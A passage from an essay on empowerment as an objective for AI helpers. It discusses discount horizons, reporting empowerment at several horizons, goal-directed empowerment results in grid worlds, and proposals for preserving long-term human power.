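Impatience is the axiom most open to dispute. It requires 3 bits of power now and 1 bit later to be better than 1 bit now and 3 bits later, although someone saving for old age might prefer the opposite. It also gives less weight to later generations. At γ_r = 0.97 per year, power a century from now has about 5 percent of the weight of power today. Discounting isn't mathematically necessary here, because the model assumes that the world ends after finitely many steps, so the sum would be finite without it.

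Stating the axioms lets critics see which assumptions to dispute, though it doesn't make the result neutral. Someone who rejects the impatience axiom can work out what changes without it. A designer who writes only "n = 3" has also made a judgement about time, but has given others no reason to accept or reject it.

### Whether a disclosed horizon is good enough

A designer could reply that neutrality is too much to ask, because any objective that involves the future has to weigh sooner against later. A documented horizon that suits the task may be enough. This is convincing for the pendulum that Jung and colleagues balanced with a three-step horizon, because the designer wanted it upright, could see whether it was, and could change the horizon if it fell.

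The reply is weaker for helpers. Choosing a horizon to suit a task means using information about the task, so the designer can no longer claim that the helper works without any. Effects can also outlast the task, as when a helper on a two-minute errand lets a gate lock permanently. Disclosing the horizon does little for a bystander who never agreed to it, or for a user who can't tell what γ = 0.9 will mean in practice. A disclosed, task-based horizon seems good enough when the user can see the effects and undo them, but not when the helper can cause permanent losses beyond the horizon.

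Reporting empowerment at several horizons would make such losses easier to notice. For the crate and the gate, the report could look like this:

| Horizon | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better action | Clear crate | Clear crate | Clear crate | Clear crate | Wedge gate |
| Lead | 0.58 bits | 1.22 bits | 1 bit | 0.68 bits | 1 bit |

The helper could then ask the person whether they might want to go more than four steps away. This is easier to answer than a question about discount factors, and the person doesn't have to reveal where they are going. In a deterministic world the extra figures take almost no additional computation, because a search that looks five steps ahead also finds the states one to four steps away.

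The designer still chooses which horizons to report. A report that stopped at four steps would show the crate as the better option at every horizon. Including the number of places the person could ever reach would guard against this, because it would reflect the permanent loss of the hall, however far away the hall was. A cautious helper could act on its own when one option dominates and ask the person when the horizons disagree, if there is time.

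### Adding a goal

Another response is to give the agent some information about what to aim for. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, keep the ordinary definition but add a condition. The maximum now covers only those probability distributions over action sequences whose expected value for a given goal is at least some threshold:

maximise I(A_1 … A_h ; S_h | s), subject to expected value ≥ threshold

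Here h is the measurement horizon. The expected value counts the whole remaining route to the goal, so a goal far beyond h can still influence the agent. In practice, a trade-off parameter, µ, replaces the threshold. At µ = 0 the result is ordinary empowerment, and at very high values of µ the agent takes the best route to the goal.

They tested the measure in a nine-by-nine grid with walls, where each move went sideways by accident 20 percent of the time and the agent lost one point per step until it reached the goal. At µ = 0, two-step empowerment averaged 1.93 bits, and an agent that chose two actions for empowerment before heading to the goal scored an average of 1.78 points less than one that headed there directly. Both figures fell towards zero as µ rose. At µ = 0.25, the agent always reached the goal, but went through places with high empowerment where it could.

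In another grid, with a four-step horizon, the shortest route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel. At µ = 0.03 the agent stopped at the entrance, and at µ = 0.04 it stopped one cell inside. At µ = 0.17 it reached the goal from every starting point. Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the stopping as caution, since the agent stays where it could still serve a different goal if the current one changed, but for someone whose goal is certain, the agent has just failed to reach it.

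Even with a goal added, the designer therefore has to choose a horizon, as well as a value for µ, which affects how much the horizon matters. At µ = 0, only the horizon limits which options count. As µ rises, the goal determines more of the agent's behaviour, and once the agent takes the best route regardless of empowerment, changing h has no effect.

Heitzig and Potham suggest two other ways to combine goals with a measure of power. In the first, an AI system could pursue its user's goals but avoid any action expected to reduce long-term human power below what it would be if today's level lasted. The designer would still have to choose γ_r, which determines how much a distant loss counts. In the second, the system could start by treating all possible goals equally and give more weight to some as it learned about the person. Evidence about how soon people want things could then replace part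 of the designer's guess about time, but the system might get their goals wrong, a risk empowerment was meant to avoid.
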